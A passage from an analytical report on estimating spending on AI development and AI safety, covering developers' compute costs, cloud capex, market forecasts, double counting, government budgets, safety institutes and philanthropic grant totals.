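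Epoch AI then estimated how much of the spending on research computing went on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. It took the models that OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025 and worked out what each final run would have cost at cloud prices. This window runs three months later than calendar year 2024 because a company trains a model before releasing it. The final runs came to about $500 million, or 10 per cent of spending on research computing. The other 90 per cent went on smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

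Estimating capabilities spending by adding up the cost of training well-known models can miss most of it. For OpenAI in 2024, this method would have counted one dollar in ten spent on research computing and one in fourteen spent on all computing. Epoch AI has since found a similar pattern at other developers.

| Developer and year | Research and training | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
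| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | Press reports, analysed by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | Stanford HAI's total of $16.3 billion, split roughly in half |
| OpenAI, 2026 | part of about $50 billion | part of about $50 billion | Epoch AI's figure for committed spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Projections reported near the end of the year, analysed by Epoch AI |

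During 2025, Epoch AI used a projection that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on research computing that year, which is close to the figure in the table. The $50 billion for 2026 is roughly three times the 2025 budget. OpenAI has committed to spend that amount, but what it pays could differ. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI says how the money will be split between research and serving users. If the split were the same as in 2025, about $25 billion would go to research, but the split can change quickly with the number of users.

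Some of the Anthropic figures are estimates, despite their precision. Epoch AI took them from reporting by The Information, which had seen the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025. These showed revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion on that measure. The Information reported the $4.1 billion for training directly. Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion for inference from a gross margin of 40 per cent, treating the direct costs, the other 60 per cent of revenue, as entirely computing. If some of that money went on customer support or payment fees, inference cost less than $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else, including whatever Anthropic pays its safety teams.

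Research accounted for about 71 per cent of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, it accounted for 60 per cent. None of these figures comes from audited accounts. Developers that sell shares to the public, as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai have done, may provide better evidence because they have to publish accounts. But both are much smaller than OpenAI, so their proportions may not apply to larger developers.

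### Cash paid this year or equipment used up

During a building boom, capex is much larger than depreciation, which spreads the same purchases over many years.

In the third quarter of 2026, for example, about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally has a useful life of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. If all $51.4 billion of that quarter's capex was for technical infrastructure, the servers and networking equipment would have cost $33.4 billion and would add $5.6 billion a year to depreciation. The data centres would have cost $18 billion and would add between $0.4 billion and $2.6 billion a year. Together, the quarter's purchases would add only about $6 billion to $8 billion to costs in each of the next few years.

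These lives are estimates. If better chips make today's servers worthless after three years, depreciating them over six understates the yearly cost by half. Microsoft's change also lowers the yearly cost, but by less. A $15 billion building costs $1 billion a year over 15 years and $600 million a year over 25.

Capex is the better measure of how much companies are investing in future capability, and it is suitable for comparison with grants paid in the same year. Depreciation plus electricity and other running costs is closer to the value of the computing that researchers and customers used that year. The rent a developer pays also reflects yearly use, because the cloud company sets it to recover the cost of its machines over time. Dividing OpenAI's $7 billion of rent by Microsoft's 2024 capex would therefore be a poor way to estimate OpenAI's share of Microsoft's machines.

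### A rough descent from $410 billion

Multiplying the shares together shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. The amounts are in billions of dollars, for 2025.

| Step | Share kept | Amount left | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies | all | 410 | Company accounts |
| Equipment and buildings for AI | 60–85% | 246–349 | Partial disclosure at the top, judgement at the bottom |
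| Capacity for frontier developers | 30–50% | 74–174 | Epoch AI's estimate at the top, judgement at the bottom |
| Capacity for their research and training | 50–70% | 37–122 | Reported costs of two developers |

The third step assumes that frontier developers' share of the four companies' new capacity roughly equals their share of computing worldwide. It could well be higher, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from these companies. An estimator who counts the capacity to run models as capabilities spending stops at an earlier step, with a total of $246 billion to $349 billion if all customers are included.

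OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12 billion on research computing in 2025, well below the range of $37 billion to $122 billion. Some of the gap is the computing that Google, Meta and xAI use for their own models. Much of the rest arises because the range covers equipment that will be used for research over several years, while the $12 billion covers one year's use. The better way to estimate current research effort is to start from the developers' bills and add guesses for the missing companies.

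### The widest totals

Gartner and IDC count much more than spending on building AI systems. Both sell forecasts to technology companies that want to know the size of their market, so a phone with AI features is as relevant to them as a data centre.

Gartner (2025) put worldwide AI spending in 2024 at $988 billion, about four times the four companies' capex that year. Smartphones with generative AI accounted for $245 billion and AI-capable personal computers for another $51 billion, so these devices were 30 per cent of the total. Services, such as helping organisations plan and install AI, came to $259 billion. Spending on generative AI models was $5.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of the total.

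Gartner's 2025 figure for AI phones, $298 billion, seems to include the full price of the phones. *The AI Supercycle*, a presentation by IDC's head of research (Whalen, 2026), gives figures for 2025 of 1.26 billion smartphones at an average price of $458, which makes a world market of about $578 billion. Gartner's figure is about half of that, and AI components alone could hardly cost so much. Counting the full price means that someone who replaces a broken phone with an AI phone adds hundreds of dollars to "AI spending", even if they never use the AI features.

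The 2024 total also includes separate lines for AI servers ($140 billion) and AI chips ($139 billion). Most of the expensive AI chips end up inside servers, and Gartner doesn't explain whether it excludes those from the chip line. If it includes them, the total counts some hardware twice.

Later editions rearrange the categories and include devices in "AI infrastructure", so readers can no longer subtract them. Gartner (2026) also raised its total for 2025 from $1.48 trillion to $1.76 trillion. Its forecast for 2026 was $2.02 trillion in September 2025, $2.59 trillion in May 2026 and $2.75 trillion in November 2026, the last as reported in Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. Two writers can therefore cite Gartner for the same year and differ by over $700 billion. Gartner attributes part of the rise in server spending to higher memory prices,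 which make the same machine cost more without adding any computing. Rising prices also inflate the capex totals in this way.

IDC's widest figure is much lower than Gartner's. Whalen's presentation appears to put AI spending at $940 billion in 2026, rising to $2.1 trillion in 2029, and covers infrastructure, platforms and tools, applications, and services. Devices don't fully explain the difference. Gartner's 2025 edition forecast $538 billion of spending on AI phones and computers in 2026, and subtracting that from its May 2026 total still leaves over $2 trillion. The two companies must also count software, services or hardware differently, but Whalen gives no definitions that would show which.

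IDC also publishes the narrower hardware series that Fernandez describes, and projects a total of $497 billion for 2026, up about 56 per cent (IDC 2026). This series is the most useful of these totals for estimating capabilities spending because it excludes phones and consultants, though it also excludes buildings. Gartner's total is suited to estimating how much people will spend on products that contain AI, but comparing it with spending on safety research would mean counting every new phone as spending to make AI more powerful.

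### Counting the same $10 billion four times

Estimates of AI spending can count the same money more than once. Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into an AI developer, the developer pays all of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends all of it on chips. The same $10 billion appears in a database of deals, the developer's costs, the cloud company's capex and the chip company's sales. Adding the four figures gives $40 billion of AI spending, although the investor put in only $10 billion, which bought $10 billion worth of chips.

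The remedy is to count money at only one point in the chain. Counting what investors put in shows how much outside finance AI attracts, but misses what Google and Meta spend from their own funds. Developers' costs are best for separating research from serving users, but few developers publish them. Capex comes from audited accounts and covers self-funded building, but doesn't show who uses the machines. Chip sales include purchases by private and foreign companies, but leave out buildings, power and staff.

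An estimate can still include spending that never passes through the chosen point. If the developer in the example pays $2 billion to its staff and only $8 billion to the cloud company, capex is $8 billion. Adding the salaries gives the correct total of $10 billion, because none of that money reached the cloud company.

Real payments are harder to follow because they fall in different years. A cloud company often borrows to buy chips before its customers pay, so the capex might appear in 2025 and the rent from 2026 to 2030. An estimator who adds capex and rent each year will count the chips twice over the whole period, even though no single year contains two matching amounts. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so adding Google's rent to SpaceX's capex would count part of that capacity twice.

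When an investor also sells computing, its investment can return to it as revenue. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI paid Microsoft about $7 billion to rent computing in 2024. That revenue helps Microsoft pay for more servers. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much of the rent came from Microsoft's own money, because OpenAI also had customers and other investors, but estimators don't need that figure to avoid double counting. A total built from capex should include Microsoft's servers and leave out both the investment and the rent, while a total built from developers' costs should include the $7 billion and leave out the servers.

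Meta may be entering a similar circular financing arrangement with its chip suppliers. It plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. If those companies provide some of the money and Meta spends it on their chips, the purchase will appear in Meta's capital expenditure, so adding the securities to the total would count the same money twice.

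## Government spending on AI development and on AI safety

Governments pay for only a small part of AI development. American federal agencies had about $4.2 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2025, roughly 1 per cent of the four big cloud companies' capital investment that year. Governments provide a far larger share of the money for AI safety. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million for 2025–26, which is more than any funder in Manifund's table gave in 2025 except Coefficient Giving.

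Estimators use the same method for both totals. They find the budget line, check that no earlier announcement already included the money, and convert the amount into dollars for a single year.

### Reading a budget line

Budget documents mix amounts from different stages of spending. In the United States, the president requests money, Congress approves an amount, agencies sign contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work proceeds. The request can be a poor guide to the amount Congress approves. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting $150 million from research and standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress rejected the cut and gave the agency $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS conference bill summary*.

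In federal research tables, "actual" usually means final budget authority, which is permission to spend, so the figure is closer to a commitment than to a disbursement. British plans are even less firm, since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes its published allocations as a guide that won't necessarily match what it spends (DSIT, 2025).

Financial years also differ, with the American one starting in October and the British one in April. AISI's budget is £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for 2026–27. Adding a quarter of the first to three quarters of the second gives £61.5 million for calendar year 2026.

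The dollar amounts below use exchange rates close to the 2025 averages, about $1.32 to the pound, $1.13 to the euro and $0.72 to the Canadian dollar. The choice of rate rarely matters much. AISI's £66 million is $83 million at $1.25 to the pound and $89 million at $1.35, and most differences in how spending is defined change the figures by more than that.

### Federal AI research in the United States

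The best official source on US federal AI spending is NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress from the programme that coordinates federal computing research. It separates spending on "core" AI, which covers projects mainly about AI, from the AI portion of projects whose main subject is something else, such as robotics or data management. NITRD gives general methods for machine vision as an example of core work but counts research on robots elsewhere.

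| Federal AI research, in millions of dollars | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI portion of other research | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |
| of which Department of War, including DARPA | 805.6 | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| of which all other agencies | 3,105.7 | 3,336.8 | 2,186.7 |

The last two rows are sums of the agencies' own entries. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has no entry for AI portions of other research, although it had an estimated $730.8 million for electronics in 2025. Either none of that work counts as AI or DARPA doesn't report the AI share, so the defence row may be too low. The row for other agencies includes about $86 million in 2025 for the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Some estimators would count that money as defence spending.

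The 2025 column is the one to quote for now, because the 2026 column lists requested amounts, and NITRD notes that final amounts in priority areas tend to exceed requests.

The second row is much less reliable than the first. In 2025, $975.7 million of it, more than half, comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency. NIH counts 40.3 per cent of its large-scale data research as AI in 2024, in 2025 and in the 2026 request, although the budget for that research falls by almost 40 per cent over the period. Its shares for software research (34.7 per cent) and for research on human interaction with computers (37.7 per cent) also stay the same. NIH appears to be applying fixed percentages rather than adding up AI projects each year, so these amounts are not good evidence of a trend in AI research.

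Much of NIH's AI work presumably applies AI to medicine and doesn't make AI systems more powerful. To estimate total capabilities spending, I would use the core figure of $2.36 billion and treat the full $4.19 billion as an upper bound for reported research.

The Department of Energy had an estimated $771.8 million in 2025 for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications, which includes its supercomputers, but it reported only $60 million of that, or 8 per cent, as AI. If AI makes up a larger share of researchers' use of the machines, the AI total should be higher. The National AI Research Resource, the dedicated scheme for sharing AI computing with academics, is small by comparison. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports $30 million for it in a bill that the House of Representatives passed.

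The federal figures omit classified programmes, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT research and development spending analysis* points out. They also cover only research, so they exclude purchases such as chatbot subscriptions for agency staff.

An older NITRD series probably leaves out most defence research, so comparing it with the newer total of $4.19 billion would show growth that did not happen. The older series is labelled "nondefense", although its list of agencies includes several Pentagon offices. Its amount for 2024, about $3.01 billion with supplementary funds, is close to the $3.11 billion for non-defence agencies in the newer tables. Its amount for 2025, $3,316.1 million, was a request.

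### The defence request for 2027

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requests $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning computing centres and portable units for military use. It also requests $2.4 billion for classified work on deterrence and $500 million for projects that use AI in tasks such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. The three lines total $48.9 billion, almost twelve times the federal AI research total for 2025.

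The funding requested for military computing is unusually uncertain because it belongs to a $350 billion package that depends on Congress passing another budget reconciliation bill, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request*. It should not be counted in totals for 2025 or 2026. If Congress approves it, military computing would become the largest item of public spending on AI capabilities by a wide margin.

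Press accounts of the same programme's funding range from $4.2 billion to about $46 billion. The lower figure, in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, comes from the procurement volume of the budget, where the programme had no funding in 2025 or 2026. Most of the remaining $42 billion or so is probably in the research accounts, which contain more than $100 billion of the same package.

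A wide definition gives a higher total. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also includes $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Adding both to the AI lines gives $123.1 billion. But the drone money pays for interceptors, leased logistics sites and thousands of container platforms, and very little of that makes AI systems more powerful.

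Some of the infrastructure money would go to computing centres that contractors own and operate. An estimator who already counts the contractors' capital spending would have to leave those payments out to avoid double counting.

### Britain and money announced more than once

The British government can truthfully announce the same money as part of four different totals, so an estimator has to trace each amount back to its source. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, which it calls a record. That money is part of the £38.6 billion that UKRI will invest between 2026–27 and 2029–30. UKRI's budget is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's £58.5 billion for research, which is in turn part of the £86 billion that the government has promised for research overall.

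Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports another £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI in Britain. This includes money for expanding public AI computing, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, and £240 million for AISI. The £240 million is AISI's £60 million a year for four years, so adding it to the £2 billion would count it twice. Since it is safety spending, subtracting it leaves £1.76 billion for development, or £440 million a year if the money covers the same four years.

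UKRI's £1.6 billion comes to £400 million a year, but some or all of it may already be counted in the action plan. Greenberg, a journalist at the technology site DIGIT, notes that UKRI's figure includes work it carries out for DSIT. British spending on AI development would be about £440 million a year if the action plan includes all of UKRI's money and £840 million if it includes none, or roughly $580 million to $1.1 billion. The published documents don't narrow this range.

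### The European Union and "mobilised" money

The best-known European figure is the €200 billion that the European Commission said it aimed to "mobilise" through InvestAI, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in February 2025. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this through a separate initiative. The EU scheme was to add €50 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. At most a quarter of the total is therefore public money, and some of that is not new, because the Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes.

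Governments mobilise private money by paying part of a project's cost or taking on some of its risk. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money attracts two pounds of private research investment on average in the long run. A minister could use that estimate to describe a £100 million programme as mobilising £300 million. The private £200 million may well be real, but it will also appear in company accounts or deal databases, and some companies would have spent their share anyway.

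Counting loans can inflate the totals further. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in minerals, manufacturing and technology, is seeking $20 billion to support loans under a lending authority of $200 billion. The $20 billion is a credit subsidy, roughly the expected cost to the taxpayer, which makes it the only figure comparable with a grant. The amount lent could be several times larger, and a total that includes the borrowers' own money would be larger still.

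The Commission says it invests about €1 billion (about $1.1 billion) a year in AI through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, its research and digital programmes. This is a better starting point for estimating yearly public spending, though it leaves out most national spending, including what member states pay towards shared supercomputers. Britain also pays into Horizon Europe, and DSIT lists £2.7 billion for contributions to EU programmes in 2025–26. Counting Horizon projects under the EU and also counting Britain's payment towards them would count the same money twice.

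### China

Estimates of Chinese public spending differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because they measure different things. In 2019, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology provisionally estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. Its researchers had to infer the AI share of general research programmes and had little direct evidence about military spending. Stanford HAI's figure of $184 billion invested by state-backed funds averages just under $8 billion a year. In 2025, Bank of America analysts projected that the government would account for up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) of that year's capital spending on AI in China.

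All three figures could be roughly right, since the first covers research, the second purchases of stakes in companies, and the third construction and equipment. Adding them could count some money twice, because a state fund might invest in a company that then builds a data centre.

It is also hard to say which bodies count as the government. A local authority might provide cheap land, a state-owned bank might offer a loan, and a state-owned telecoms company might supply a data centre. Only the land is plainly a public subsidy, and it may never appear in a budget as AI spending. I would report the Chinese figures separately and leave them out of any total.

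### State investors in the deal data

The AI Index totals probably already include some of the Chinese state funds' later purchases, because Quid's deal data include stakes bought by governments. Adding those funds to the AI Index's corporate investment figure would count those purchases twice.

The British Sovereign AI Unit poses the same problem on a smaller scale. DSIT (2026) reports that it set up the unit in November 2025 with backing of up to £500 million, and that a new fund will support British AI firms. If the unit bought £20 million of new shares in a start-up, Quid would record a £20 million private investment, and the British budget would include the same £20 million. An estimator who can identify the purchase should subtract £20 million from the budget line. Otherwise, it is safest to leave the whole £500 million out of the public total, which would lower the British range by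 £125 million a year.

Research grants to universities don't have this problem, because no company sells shares to receive them.

### Safety institutes

AISI, which began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, has the largest published budget of any government safety institute. Its budget for 2025–26 is £66 million (about $87 million). This then falls by 9 per cent to £60 million and stays there until 2029–30, so inflation will reduce it further in real terms. DSIT says the money is for maintaining current operations.

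DSIT says that AISI has tested over 30 advanced models and has more than 100 technical staff, so its budget comes to as much as £660,000 for each technical employee. Their salaries can't explain that amount, so much of the money must go on computing, other staff and outside research. Multiplying the number of staff by a typical salary, a common way to estimate the cost of company safety teams, would badly underestimate AISI's spending.

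The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has much less funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the congressional instructions for fiscal year 2026, which allow "up to" $10 million for expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI and reserve at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. The $10 million appears to be part of the $55 million, so the two shouldn't be added.

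A narrow count of American institute funding would use $10 million or less, and a broad one might use all $55 million, since measuring whether AI systems work reliably helps to prevent harm. Either way, the federal development total probably already includes this money, because NITRD's AI category covers security, standards and evaluation. NIST had an estimated $47.1 million in that category for 2025. Counting that amount as safety spending instead would lower the development total by only 1 per cent but increase the narrow count almost fivefold.

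The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and also promotes European AI. When it opened in 2024, only one of its five units had safety as its title. Reports at the time put its initial funding at €46.5 million, largely from existing budgets. If that was a yearly amount, the safety share could be anywhere from a fifth of it, about $11 million, to the full $53 million if all of the office's work counts as safety. I would put it nearer the middle, because enforcing the rules on dangerous models is safety work under almost any definition.

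Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. Singapore made an existing university centre its institute. The centre started in 2022 with S$50 million, or roughly $8 million a year over five years, but it also works on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. The Japanese and South Korean institutes are parts of larger public bodies, so estimators have to separate the institutes' costs from those of their hosts.

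### Public programmes for safety research

Governments also pay outside researchers. The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. This report assumes the money is spread over four years, which gives just under £15 million (about $19 million) a year. Counting all of ARIA's £184 million budget for 2025–26 as AI safety spending would overstate the programme's annual spending about twelvefold.

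The Alignment Project, run by AISI, has more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Only some of this is public money. Manifund names Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among its backers, but does not give a breakdown by funder. Counting all £27 million as British public spending would therefore overstate that spending, and adding it to a list that already includes giving by Schmidt Sciences and the companies would count some of the money twice. The government's share may also come from AISI's normal budget.

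AISI also leads a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It is safer to count the fund as part of AISI's £66 million unless an estimator can show that it has a separate budget.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for research on safe learning systems, at $10 million a year for 2023 and 2024. It asked for ways to test AI systems in unfamiliar conditions, monitor them and inspect their internal logic. The total includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving.

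Of the programme's announced $20 million, $15 million was public money, or $7.5 million a year if the private money was spread evenly. Adding the full $20 million to a list of Open Philanthropy's grants counts its $5 million contribution twice and gives $25 million for the programme.

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the NSF. Both agencies report their AI research to NITRD, so the programme's money is presumably already in their budget lines. An estimator who counts it as safety spending should also subtract it from the development total to avoid counting it twice.

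### What universities contribute

Public spending on AI safety is hardest to estimate for university research, because no single budget line covers all of it. A professor might spend a third of her time on safety, while her students have government scholarships and her laboratory runs on a foundation grant.

A January 2025 overview of AI safety funding uses a model to estimate the academic contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, excluding research that the main safety foundations already fund. Its best guess is about $1 million.

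The main assumption is about whose work to count. The low figure includes only academics connected with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long supported work on severe AI risks. The high figure also includes researchers outside the movement who study related topics such as robustness, transparency and safe reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error without letting it take dangerous actions). There are far more of these researchers, so counting even a small part of each one's work adds a lot to the total.

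Suppose 1,000 academics work on such topics at a cost of $200,000 each, for a total of $200 million. The contribution is $1 million if 0.5 per cent of their work helps with severe risks, and $64 million if 32 per cent does. Nobody has measured that share, and experts could disagree about it even if they agreed about every grant.

The best guess is near the bottom of the range because most of the academic groups that work directly on safety seem to depend on foundation money. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for example, received an $11 million grant over five years from Open Philanthropy. Excluding such money is correct in a total that also includes the foundations, but $1 million still looks low. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one of several themes. Counting a tenth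 of that as safety spending and spreading that tenth over eight years gives about $1.9 million a year, almost twice the best guess for all universities.

With the NSF programme added, the overview's best guess for 2023 is $11 million. That figure includes Open Philanthropy's share, so public spending should be closer to $8.5 million.

### Yearly public spending

The amounts below are in dollars, and the ratings show how reliable each one is as a yearly figure for its row. The safety rows with current budgets total $140 million to $190 million a year if CAISI receives its full $10 million and universities contribute $1 million. AISI accounts for around half of the total.

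| Side | Item | Period | Yearly amount | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | US federal AI research, non-defence | Fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | Medium: NIH's share seems to rest on fixed percentages |
| Development | US federal AI research, defence | Fiscal 2025 | $0.85 billion | Medium: omits classified work |
| Development | US military AI infrastructure and projects | Fiscal 2027 | $48.9 billion | Low: a request that depends on Congress |
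| Development | EU research and digital programmes | Typical recent year | about $1.1 billion | Medium: omits most national spending |
| Development | United Kingdom | Average, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | $0.6–1.1 billion | Low: unknown overlap between UKRI and DSIT |
| Development | China | 2018 to 2025, by estimate | a few billion to $56 billion | Very low: the estimates measure different things |
| Safety | UK AISI | 2025–26 | $87 million | High |
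| Safety | US CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | High for the ceiling, lower for actual spending |
| Safety | EU AI Office | From 2024 | $11–53 million | Low: mixed duties and an unclear period |
| Safety | Canadian institute | Average over five years | $7 million | Medium: an even split of a five-year sum |
| Safety | Singapore's institute | Average over five years | $8 million | Low: the host centre also does other work |
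| Safety | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Average over four years | $19 million | Low: the yearly split is an assumption |
| Safety | NSF safety programme, public part | 2023 and 2024 | $7.5 million | Medium: assumes an even split of the private money |
| Safety | Universities, excluding foundation money | Typical year | $1 million (range $0.2–64 million) | Very low: depends on whose work counts |

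## Adding up grants for AI safety

Private donors give more to AI safety than governments do, but no budget document lists all their gifts, so estimators have to add up the grant lists that foundations choose to publish. For 2024, the total can be below $90 million or about $240 million, depending on which lists they use and when they consult them. For 2025, it is around $500 million.

### From grant lists to a total

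The January 2025 overview of AI safety funding, an update of a 2023 version, follows the usual procedure. Its author listed the main funders, downloaded their grant databases and kept the grants for research on severe risks from advanced AI. The author then removed grants from one listed funder to another and added up the rest by year. The three main funders were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF mostly gave small grants to individuals and new projects.

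Deciding which grants count as AI safety takes judgement. For example, the overview lists Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant of $6.9 million to Epoch AI as an AI safety grant. A stricter estimator could leave it out, arguing that measuring AI progress doesn't make any system safer. That would cut the overview's 2023 figure for Open Philanthropy, $46 million, by 15 per cent.

When a fund supports several causes without labelling its grants clearly, estimators often count a percentage of the total as AI safety spending. LTFF gave $6.67 million in 2023, and the overview attributes about two thirds of that to AI safety. The overview's 2024 figure for SFF is also two thirds of the SFF grants it found. But the AI share of SFF's grants was about 86 per cent in 2025, so a percentage from an earlier year can quickly go out of date.

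Removing transfers between funders prevents double counting. LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and passed it on in its own grants. The overview excludes the gift to LTFF and counts LTFF's grants, so its total measures the money that reaches projects. An estimator could instead measure the money that leaves the original donors, by counting the gift and excluding the grants it funded. The two methods give slightly different yearly totals if a fund receives money in December and spends it the following spring.

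Totals based on published grants can include money that recipients later returned or never received. The FTX Future Fund, set up by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August. The overview therefore stops counting at the start of August, but the $32 million may still be too high if the fund never paid some of its earlier grants.

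The overview's chart also leaves out a 2021 cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Counting it would have made 2021 look like a record year for safety work. FLI's grants to others have been far smaller, at an estimated $5 million in 2024 and $7.08 million in 2025.

### The overview's total for 2024

| Source | 2024, in millions of dollars |
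|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| SFF | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation safety programme | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| FLI | 5.0 |
| LTFF | 4.0 |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| Total | 111.2 |

The total of $111.2 million is not purely philanthropic. Without the rows for the National Science Foundation, OpenAI and the AI Safety Fund, the total is $88.3 million, and Open Philanthropy gave 72 per cent of that.

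An early estimate put spending on the field at about $9 million in 2017. If it counted the same kinds of spending as the $111.2 million figure for 2024, funding grew by about 43 per cent a year over that period. The two figures probably cover different things, but the field was clearly tiny before large language models brought AI risk to public attention.

Predictions of how much funders will give can be far off when they are based on how much money the funders have. Before the 2024 data came out, a reader of the overview assumed that FLI could get $300 million for its cryptocurrency and spend it over ten years, or $30 million a year. The overview's later estimate for FLI was one sixth of that yearly amount. The same reader expected $80 million from Open Philanthropy, which was more than the overview's figure but less than Open Philanthropy's own.

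### The Funder Bulletin

The most current list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The 1 November 2026 edition gives the amounts below, in millions of dollars. Manifund wrote the Bulletin mainly for people looking for grants, and warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Two public grant lists; a stated plan |
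| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A staff member's post; a target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An online profile; an "up to" figure for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | A job advertisement |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Its own published totals |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for a first round of grants |
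| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | Manifund's estimate; private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | An announced programme; Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Running totals, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | Jan Beckers's pledge, spread over several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Its own records, extended to a full year |
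| Transformative AI Fund, formerly LTFF | 1.2 | 4 | A grants database; money left to spend |
| Sum | 566.2 | 1,852 | |

Only $128 million of the 2026 sum, from SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund, consists of grants that funders have already made or decided. The other $1.72 billion, or 93 per cent, comes from plans, targets, pledges and estimates.

Funders' recent forecasts have often been too low. SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, then recommended $63.13 million. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors choose projects together, expected $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that the funder's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September that giving was on track to almost triple.

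Others were too high. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money does not seem to have materialised, and the foundation has removed the announcement from its website. Longview's $200 million target is also no longer on its website, though it still expects to give substantially more in 2026 than in 2025.

A full-year estimate based on a part-year total also depends on the assumed pace of giving. BlueDot, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, gave about $9.14 million by 1 November. Multiplying that by 12/10 gives the Bulletin's figure of $11 million. But BlueDot gave $1.18 million in the last 17 days of that period, and at that pace its total for the year would be over $13 million.

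The expected amounts may also rise or fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depend heavily on AI, as do those of the OpenAI Foundation and donors employed by AI companies. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore reduce several rows of the table at once. The collapse of FTX in 2022 reduced the expected grants of a single funder.

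### Overlaps and omissions

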